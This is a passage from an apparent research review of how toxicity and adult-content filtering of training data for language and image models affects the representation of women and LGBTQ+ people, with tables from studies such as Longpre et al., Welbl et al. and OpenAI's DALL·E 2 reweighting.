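Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger set of experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, so they could compare the list with Perspective. They also inverted the usual filter by removing the least toxic 8% of documents.

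The table shows three results for each model. The first is how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening was toxic. The second is the share of continuations that were toxic when the opening mentioned a gender, race or religion. The third is the average score, calculated from the published figures, on four tests of recognising toxic text, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic after harmless openings | Toxic after openings about groups | Recognising toxicity |
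|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 90.1 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 88.9 |
| C4 word list | 79% | 31.8% | 2.3% | 87.3 |
| Perspective, above 0.5 removed | 76% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 87.3 |
| Perspective, above 0.3 removed | 61% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 84.3 |

This study's closest result on gender comes from openings about groups. Filtering at the strictest setting reduced toxic output about groups by more than two thirds, but the score combines gender with race and religion, and none of the openings mentioned a sexual orientation.

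The word list reduced toxic output only slightly less than Perspective did, while removing a similar amount of text. The main argument against the list is therefore about whose text it removes.

Filtering for quality, unlike filtering for toxicity, made models' output more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9% of C4 that looked least like Wikipedia and books, the share of harmless prompts that the model continued with toxic text rose from 41.8% to 46.0%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters keep toxic sentences more often than ordinary ones. But removing the highest-quality text also raised the share, to 44.3%, so the toxic sentences that quality filters keep can't be the whole explanation.

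Developers still filter training text for toxicity. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, trained partly on examples of gender- and sexuality-based bias. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how much of the text was abusive. A cut of this size may do little to reduce toxic output. When Longpre and colleagues used Perspective to remove about 5% of C4, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell only from 41.8% to 40.3%.

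### A weaker grasp of hate speech

A chatbot that never writes slurs may still need to recognise them, for example when a user asks whether a message is homophobic. Companies also use language models to moderate what people post.

Longpre and colleagues tested how well models recognise toxicity by fine-tuning each one on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then having it score new examples. They measured the probability that a model ranked a random toxic text above a random harmless one. With the strictest Perspective filter, the average probability fell from 88.9% to 84.3%, even though every model had received the same fine-tuning.

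Most of this fall came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, which contains subtler, machine-written hostility towards minorities, including sexual minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The two sets of scores reported for the unfiltered C4 baseline differ by up to 1.9 points on single tests, so the 0.9-point fall on ToxiGen could be noise. Filtering clearly made some hate speech harder for the model to recognise, but these results give little evidence that it did so for subtle hostility towards minorities.

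The filtered models were also slightly worse at answering general questions, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest setting. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be because the models had less text to learn from.

### Text about women and gay people

The first evidence that reducing toxicity could harm minorities came from an already trained model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, on comments that labellers had judged non-toxic. They also tried methods that steer a model's output without changing its training data. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets.

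One of the steering methods raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". The second figure combines sexuality with religion, and both come from steering rather than filtering. But Xu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on non-toxic comments has the same flaw, because both methods learn from the same labels. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the comments left after screening mention minorities less often, and the model learns to avoid mentioning them as well as abusing them.

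Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering the pretraining data also affects how well a model predicts text about women. They measured the loss, the average prediction error per token, on Wikipedia sentences about actors. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412). The models trained on filtered data had a higher loss for both, but it rose more for women.

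This gap could understate the problem. Suppose a program filters a model's output and lets through only 1% of the passages that mention an actress. Welbl and colleagues proved that if such a program lets through at least a fraction ε of every kind of passage, it adds at most −ln(ε)/n to the loss per token, where n is the passage's length in tokens. Each passage keeps at least a fraction ε of its original probability, and the resulting penalty is spread over all n tokens. For a passage of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the loss rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. So a model could stop mentioning actresses almost entirely while its loss hardly changed. The proof covers filters on output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that low loss can hide similar problems when the filter acts on training data.

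They also found that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that Perspective flagged as toxic, and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest filter. The share could rise this much without the filtered model insulting gay people more. If the unfiltered model produced 1,000 flagged outputs, 41 of them containing "gay", and filtering removed only other kinds of toxic text, those 41 would make up 30% once the total had fallen to about 136. One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs containing the word and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. As real abuse becomes rarer, the classifier's mistakes about gay people make up more of the flagged text, and a developer who keeps trying to lower the toxicity score will increasingly remove harmless text.

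Recent studies of filtered pretraining rarely report results by gender or sexuality. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) come closest to doing so in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models that fill in blanks in text, using a corpus for a research competition that limits training text to about 100 million words. The corpus includes children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, and 3.39% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test of stereotypes.

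Deleting the toxic sentences lowered the model's bias score significantly and slightly reduced its language ability. Weaker models tend to score as less biased on these tests. Across nine small models, the correlation between ability and bias was 0.83, so almost any damage to a model could be mistaken for a reduction in bias. Trhlik and colleagues therefore trained a control model with the same number of non-toxic sentences removed. It lost as much ability, but its bias score fell less, which is good evidence that the toxic sentences themselves had contributed to the stereotypes.

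Llama 3.3, a much larger model, also rewrote the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. Training on the rewritten text slightly improved ability but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases.

The bias score combines gender with race, religion and other categories, so a fall in the score could come mostly from one category. The corpus also has very little text about queer people, with LGBTQ+ keywords making up about 17,000 of its 100 million words (0.017%). The experiment supports removing toxic sentences to reduce stereotypes in general, but it can't show whether this helps or harms text about gay and transgender people.

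### The case for keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge a model after the training that follows pretraining, since few people use one before then. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

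Li and colleagues base their explanation on how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measure a concept's "entanglement" as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If toxicity had a cosine of 0.9 with informal speech, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity would also push it away from informal speech.

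In a toy model with 12 concepts but only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. They couldn't measure entanglement as directly in OLMo, but simple classifiers that read its internal numbers were, on average, about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity when the training data included 4chan.

They then tried to correct the models in several ways. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal numbers as it generates text, to make the output less toxic. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of two sets of prompts.

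| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

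The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. This advantage was small after fine-tuning and large after training on preference data. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% did not help the steered model further.

The strong-steering row slightly favours the 4chan model, because steering did more damage to that model's general ability. Its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a similar loss (2.85) and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, far better than the C4 model's 19.8. But it scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly worse than the C4 model's 13.3. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore less consistent than it appears in the table.

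Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This gap could be due to chance.

The earlier results from Welbl and colleagues partly conflict with this. They also steered a model trained on C4, using a different method, and after 76% of toxic openings at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. The figure was 37% for a steered model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Filtering and steering together worked better than steering alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing toxic text makes correction harder. Both studies may be right, because Welbl and colleagues compared C4 with an even cleaner version of it, while Li and colleagues added far more abuse than C4 contains. A little toxic text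 might be worse than either none or a lot, but no experiment has yet tested the whole range with one method.

There is even less evidence on gender and sexuality. ToxiGen includes hostility towards sexual minorities, but Li and colleagues report only a combined score. A steered model could also improve its Perspective score by no longer mentioning gay people. 4chan posts are no substitute for the harmless queer text that filters remove, because even if a model benefits from reading abuse about lesbians, that doesn't show whether it has learned how lesbians describe their own lives.

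### Tagging toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep hateful text in the training data and mark it as hateful. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of doing this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. One adds a classifier's score to each text, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other adds a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". When the model later writes for users, the developer puts the non-toxic tag before its output. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a shorter marker in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, putting "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line.

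The tags work because a language model learns which text tends to follow other text. If 100 of 1,000 training sentences about gay people are insults, a model trained without tags learns to produce insults about 10% of the time. If a classifier tags 90 of the insults as toxic, but also wrongly tags 270 of the 900 harmless sentences, 640 sentences get the non-toxic tag and only 10 of them are insults. A model given that tag then produces insults about 1.6% of the time. It is still trained on all 1,000 sentences and can use them to recognise abuse.

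Tagging keeps misclassified sentences in the training data, but the classifier's mistakes still affect what the model writes. Suppose the same classifier wrongly tags 5% of harmless sentences about straight people as toxic. Then 95% of those sentences get the non-toxic tag, compared with 70% of the harmless sentences about gay people. When the model is given the non-toxic tag, it will mention gay people about a quarter less often, relative to straight people, than the full data does.

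Prabhumoye and colleagues found that the numerical tags reduced the probability of toxic output by 54%, and the sentences reduced it by 61%. The models did no worse on five standard language tasks or four bias-detection tasks, so tagging seems to avoid the reduced ability to recognize toxicity that Longpre and colleagues found after deleting toxic text.

When Li and colleagues tested both methods, toxicity fell much more on openings from ToxiGen than on those from RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, the toxicity score fell from 41.4 for the uncorrected C4 model to 22.0 with numerical tags and 19.0 with sentences. On RealToxicityPrompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with numerical tags and 30.1 with sentences. Tagging also raised the loss slightly, from 2.60 to 2.71 and 2.73. Neither study reports separate effects for women or LGBTQ+ people.

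Some newer methods also rewrite harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) turned the most harmful web pages into conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. The subjects include harassment, discrimination and sexual content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) combines such conversations with a marker for unsafe text, and with rewritten passages that keep the useful facts but present the harmful material as risky.

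If a classifier mislabels safe-sex advice for gay men as adult content, a blocklist or threshold only deletes the page. Turning the page into a refusal could do more harm, because it would teach the model to decline questions on the subject.

### Filtering words instead of pages

Most filters remove a whole document even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, aiming for a model that knew little about medicine but still knew biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, using the words on both sides to tell, for instance, a biological virus from a computer virus. The method had two versions, neither of which trained the model to predict the marked tokens. One left them in the text for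 the model to read, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. When both filters reduced medical knowledge equally, the token filter reduced knowledge of biology less.

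The result about biology is the more promising for text about gender and sexuality, because a token filter could remove a slur from a lesbian's blog post and keep the rest. But medicine has its own vocabulary, while people often express prejudice in ordinary words. "Women belong in the kitchen" contains no token that a filter could sensibly remove. Rathi and Radford similarly note that a model trained on filtered text will still have seen the words of a toxic sentence in harmless contexts.

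Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If filtering sexual content had the same effect, a model might identify a question as being about sex but be unable to distinguish a request for health advice from one for pornography. It might then refuse both, though they did not test this.

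In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained models on text in which toxic tokens were marked. The models read the marked tokens but weren't trained to predict them. For example, in the sentence "He called her a slur, and she reported him", with a real slur in place of the word "slur", the model is still trained to predict "reported". Having read the slur helps it do this, so it can learn what the slur means without learning to write it.

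Researchers trained OLMo 1B, near the end of its pretraining, on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these posts made the model better at recognising toxic comments but also much more likely to write them. When the model read the toxic tokens but was not trained to predict them, it recognised toxic comments even better and wrote far fewer. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the improvement depended on including actual abuse.

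Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the method could also cause erasure. They fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors without training it to predict the authors' names. The model then used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, and often wrote "he" or "she" instead. It could still answer many questions about the authors, with 20.8% of its answers fully correct, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training. If a classifier wrongly marked "lesbian" as toxic throughout the training data, a model might likewise interpret the word correctly but almost never write it. Tests of whether the model recognises the word would not detect this.

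## Filtering and reweighting image data: DALL·E 2 and the LAION collections

Many of the captioned pictures on the web are pornographic or violent. When OpenAI filtered such pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model, it removed more pictures of women than of men. It corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. The correction restored the balance of the original data, including any bias it had.

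### What the DALL·E 2 filters removed

OpenAI started with hundreds of millions of captioned images and trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, it collected a few hundred images that belonged in it and a few hundred that didn't. Labellers then judged more images, chosen to correct the classifier's mistakes. Some were images the classifier had flagged, many of them harmless, and others resembled images it had missed.

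OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all the images that broke its content policy, even if they also caught many acceptable ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later through fine-tuning is much easier than making it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI used the same settings to train two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered model drew a smaller majority of men.

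OpenAI suspected two causes for the filter removing more images of women. Even if the data contained about as many women as men, the women may have been sexualised more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more of their images. The classifiers may also have been biased, for example by flagging swimwear on women but not on men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem, and OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed.

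OpenAI did measure the overall effect by counting words in the captions, which the filters had not used. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now make up 47.8% of their combined uses instead of 50%. This small shift hardly explains why female chief executives nearly vanished. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI published no count of the executives, so the size of the change in the output is also unclear.

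### How the weights work

OpenAI explains reweighting with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures. That leaves two cat pictures for every dog picture. Doubling the training penalty for each dog picture has the same effect as showing it to the model twice, which restores the balance.

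With real data, nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture need more weight. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Both datasets supply equal numbers of examples, so by Bayes' rule this ratio equals the share of such pictures in the unfiltered data divided by their share in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered share by the weight therefore restores the unfiltered share.

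For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of chief executives, 200 of which show women. A filter removes half of the pictures of women and a tenth of the pictures of men.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the filter | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.62 | 0.48 | |
| Weight | 1.64 | 0.91 | |
| Pictures × weight | 164 | 656 | 20% |

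The weights restore the share of women to 20% but do not raise it to 50%. OpenAI stated this limit explicitly and left the biases of the original dataset outside the project's scope.

The classifier also has to be fairly crude. A perfect one would reproduce the filter's decisions exactly. It would then give every surviving picture the same weight, because each one's share of the data has grown by the same factor (1,000/820 in the example), and equal weights would leave the balance of the data unchanged. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise broad kinds of picture but could not reliably predict whether the filter would have removed a particular one.

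With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within about 1% of their original values. Most of the other keywords OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias. OpenAI reported no results for words such as "gay" or "transgender".

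Reweighting can restore the number of women in the training data, but it can't bring back the pictures that the filter removed. If a filter deletes every photo of a woman breastfeeding, giving extra weight to photos of women at desks will correct the count, but the model still won't learn what breastfeeding looks like.

### Loosening the filter instead

For its next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). One reason was that the broad filters removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

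By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female. The looser filters may not be the cause, because OpenAI describes the same tendencies in DALL·E 2. A model can draw mostly young women when asked for people in general and mostly men when asked for executives, so a single count of women and men across all prompts can miss both stereotypes. To address DALL·E 3's defaults, OpenAI had ChatGPT add descriptions of people to vague prompts rather than changing the training data again.

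Stability AI had a similar problem with version 2.0 of its open image model, Stable Diffusion. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), its adult-content filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users found it harder to get good pictures of people. A few weeks later, the company released version 2.1, fine-tuned on data from a less aggressive filter.

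### The filter behind the LAION collections

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images with captions. LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, used CLIP to check whether each caption fits its picture. CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The filter discards a pair if the cosine similarity between the two lists is below a threshold, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M. For example, it should keep a beach photo captioned "two dogs on a beach" but discard the same photo if the caption is "IMG_2041".

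Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested this method on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection made for research on filtering. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, then searched the captions for the same identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. Captions with "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. The C4 word list had also removed text about these groups, though unlike CLIP it was meant to catch offensive words.

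This doesn't prove that CLIP itself penalises these words, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some websites caption their pictures more carefully than others. Pornography could also explain part of the gap. Of the 211 sexually explicit captions the researchers found in a sample, only 11 (5%) passed the filter. If captions with "lesbian" are explicit more often than other captions, they will pass less often even if the filter treats the harmless ones fairly. The researchers didn't read the rejected captions to check this, whereas Dodge and colleagues did read rejected text for C4.

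The association with sexual content remains in the filtered collections. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), an analysis of queer identity terms in LAION-400M, found "transsexual" strongly associated with sexual topics. It warns that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms, and that developers may then need to rebalance the data. OpenAI rebalanced its data for women, but its method would have the same limit here, because it can only give more weight to the harmless pictures left after filtering.

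To measure the effect on women, Hong and colleagues ran face-recognition software on 100,000 images and studied the 11,000 that showed exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. This drop is much larger than the third of a percentage point that the C4 word list caused in mentions of women, although the C4 study counted names rather than faces.

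Among people who looked younger than 20, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, while at older ages men were more common and passed more often. The filter also favoured some captions that matched gender stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned a woman. Hong and colleagues did not train an image model on the filtered and unfiltered pairs, so it is unknown how much these differences affect the images a model generates.

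### How much of the bias comes from the data

To compare a model's output with its training data, researchers need to know who appears in the data, which web captions often don't mention. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in all 376 million image-text pairs that were still online when they downloaded the collection. A program found 277 million people and drew a box around each. The researchers discarded boxes too small to judge, which left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

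Three multimodal models (which take both pictures and text) then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a faster classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the labels on 97.2% of the boxes kept back for testing. Two people checked 648 images and found no case where the classifier had confused a man with a woman, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. It had no category for non-binary people.

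About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Some associations were unfavourable to men, who appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the data would predict. Among captions that expressed any sentiment, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these patterns predict the gender of the people in the images a model generates. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the images that showed only men or only women. They then generated up to 100 usable images for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the same share. The correlation between the two shares was 0.80 for both models. A linear fit explained 64% of the variance for one model and 63% for the other, and the figures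 for CLIP models were similar.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. The figure measures how well the data predicts the differences between words, not how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three jobs, and 10%, 40% and 70% of the pictures a model draws. The two sets of percentages fit a straight line perfectly, so the data explains 100% of the variance. Yet for every job, women's share of the model's pictures is ten percentage points lower than their share of the training pictures.

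The two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M, so the true connection could be stronger than the measured one. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an image model's gender stereotypes largely follow its training data, because it covers thousands of words and an entire dataset.

### Why "engineer" produces so few women

If models simply copied their data, they would draw women about as often as the data shows them, and many studies have found that they draw fewer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this for 62 occupations. They took 500 training pictures per occupation from LAION and had Stable Diffusion draw 500 for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as

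|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 25% of the training pictures of engineers but 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

Much of this gap came from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that stated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 25 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, about 8 of those women and 52 of the men will have captions that leave gender out, so women make up only 13% of the mechanics in pictures with such captions. A user who types "mechanic" also leaves gender out, and the model draws what pictures with such captions usually show. For engineers, women made up 10% of the training pictures whose captions didn't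 mention gender, the same share as in the model's output.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions increasingly similar to the prompts. The table shows the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

| Training captions used in the comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 |
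| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure slightly understates amplification because more than half of the captions state a gender, and a model given the caption "female mechanic" will almost always draw a woman. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points, which is still small.

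However, Seshadri and colleagues excluded some of the worst cases, in which an occupation had mostly women in the training pictures but mostly men in the output, or the reverse. They also couldn't separate the effect of the LAION pictures from that of CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts and whose training data is secret.

The same mismatch might explain a result that seems to contradict Girrbach and colleagues. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found equal numbers of men and women in a sample of 88,714 LAION-5B images. They found 65% men in 10,000 images that SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, generated for "a photo of a person", and concluded that the data can't fully explain the bias. But they sampled LAION-5B images regardless of caption, and those captioned "person" may show more men than the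 rest.

If a model asked for an engineer produces a man nine times out of ten, its developer needs to know whether the pictures or the captions are to blame. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" may do little for the prompt "engineer", because the model can learn to associate women only with the longer phrase. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

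### Fine-tuning on balanced pictures

Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, tried to reduce bias in already trained models using synthetic images. They combined 170 professions with 57 ethnicities and various ages, genders, clothes and places to write about 89,000 prompts, and used SDXL to generate an image for each. The prompts specified roughly equal numbers of women and men. They then fine-tuned two models on the images, once with captions that stated gender and ethnicity and once with those words removed.

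They tested each model on 340 prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity. The table shows the percentage of women in the output.

| Model | Before | Captions stating gender and ethnicity | Captions without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31% | 47% | 61% |
| SDXL | 32% | 31% | 38% |

In both models, captions that omitted gender had the larger effect, as expected from the work on mechanics and engineers. Captions that stated gender had no useful effect on SDXL but improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 a lot. With captions that omitted gender, Stable Diffusion 1.5 went past an even split to 61% women, although the training pictures were balanced. Esposito and colleagues could not explain why the two models reacted differently. Developers can't assume that a model will reproduce the balance of its fine-tuning data.

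Fine-tuning did not seem to reduce image quality. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the faces generated by the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to those from the original 64.1% of the time, and found its pictures more realistic 55.1% of the time. A CLIP score measuring how well pictures match their prompts fell only slightly, from 0.2573 to 0.2543.

The balanced data may not be why the faces improved, though. SDXL is the stronger model, so training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its pictures would probably improve the faces even if all the pictures showed men. Fine-tuning a model on an unbalanced set of SDXL pictures would have settled this. The researchers also compared quality only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the comparison doesn't show how training SDXL on its own pictures would affect quality.

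The method did little for non-binary people. Only 596 of the 89,000 prompts (0.7%) specified a non-binary person, and the program that counted the results could only label them "male" or "female".

AlDahoul and colleagues balanced the genders more exactly with a different design. They divided people into twelve groups, by six racial categories and two genders, and fine-tuned SDXL separately on synthetic pictures of each group in 21 professions. This produced twelve small sets of adjustments to the model, and their program picks one at random for each new picture. Women and men then appeared about equally often in all the professions and descriptions tested, including ones absent from the fine-tuning pictures. Because the balance comes from the random choice and not from what the model has learned about each profession, the ratio can easily be set to any value, but it is the same for every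 subject.

### Images of LGBTQ+ people

Most of this research sorts faces into male and female, which can't show whether two people are a couple. In *Exclusive Flux*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI ethics, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues studied pictures of couples. They wrote 30 prompts for "a romantic couple" or variations of it and generated 160 pictures for each. The table shows the results for some of the prompts, with gender judged from appearance.

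| Word or phrase added to the prompt | Two women | Two men | Someone who looked non-binary | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| "at a Pride Parade" | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| "same-sex" | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| "non-binary" | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 85.6% |
| "queer" | 0.6% | 35.6% | 6.3% | 57.5% |
| "lesbian" | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 24.4% |
| "gay" | 0% | 79.4% | 3.1% | 17.5% |

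The first row gets the most attention in the paper but is the least informative, because most real couples are a man and a woman, and Vonderhaar and colleagues admit they can't say what the right percentage would be. The model's failure to follow plain requests is much harder to defend. When the prompt asked for a same-sex couple, more than four in five pictures showed a man and a woman, and most of the output was pornographic. The last two rows show that the model can draw two men or two women, so its training data evidently included such couples, but it did not learn to associate them with "same-sex". A caption problem like the one Seshadri and colleagues describe is a plausible cause, though nobody outside the company can inspect the training data.

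The pictures were also sexualised. Across both experiments, 54.4% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of the men in straight couples. People who looked non-binary were almost always men in feminine clothing.

Vonderhaar and colleagues present these as results for Flux, a leading image model in 2025. However, they used Fluxmania V, a variant that a user had shared on CivitAI, a website for modified image models. Its creator may have changed how it draws couples, and nudity in particular, so the figures may not hold for the original Flux.

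Older models had a different problem. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), 28% of the pictures for non-binary identity terms contained symbols or text, and 18% of those for "queer" terms contained flags. Web captions with these words may often describe banners, logos and flags rather than people. If so, developers would have to add ordinary photographs of people as well as remove pornography from the data.

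Vonderhaar and colleagues review ten ways of reducing such biases but did not test any of them on the couples in their study. Most do not change the training data. These include rewriting the prompt, adjusting a trained model's internal numbers, guiding the model as it generates an image, and hiding harmful pictures afterwards. The main exception is oversampling, which repeats pictures of a minority during training. This works like OpenAI's reweighting and depends just as much on the pictures available. If half of the training pictures of gay men show them undressed, repeating all of them will make the model produce more pictures of gay men, but the proportion showing nudity will be just as high.

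### Image models in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed studies of training data concern early versions of Stable Diffusion, because their data was public. Later versions have not clearly improved. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions, the newest from 2024, to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations.

| Model | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% |
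| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% |
| SDXL | 81.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% |

Women have historically dominated half of the 20 occupations, but men still made up 57.6% of the pictures of those occupations. Women are 74% of American teachers but were 17% of the teachers that version 2.1 generated. Seshadri and colleagues left out such reversals, so the wording of captions may explain less of the problem than their figures suggest. Version 2.1, which was trained with the filter for adult content, generated men about as often as version 1.5. This is only weak evidence that filtering need not make the imbalance worse, because Stability AI also changed the part of the model that processes prompts.

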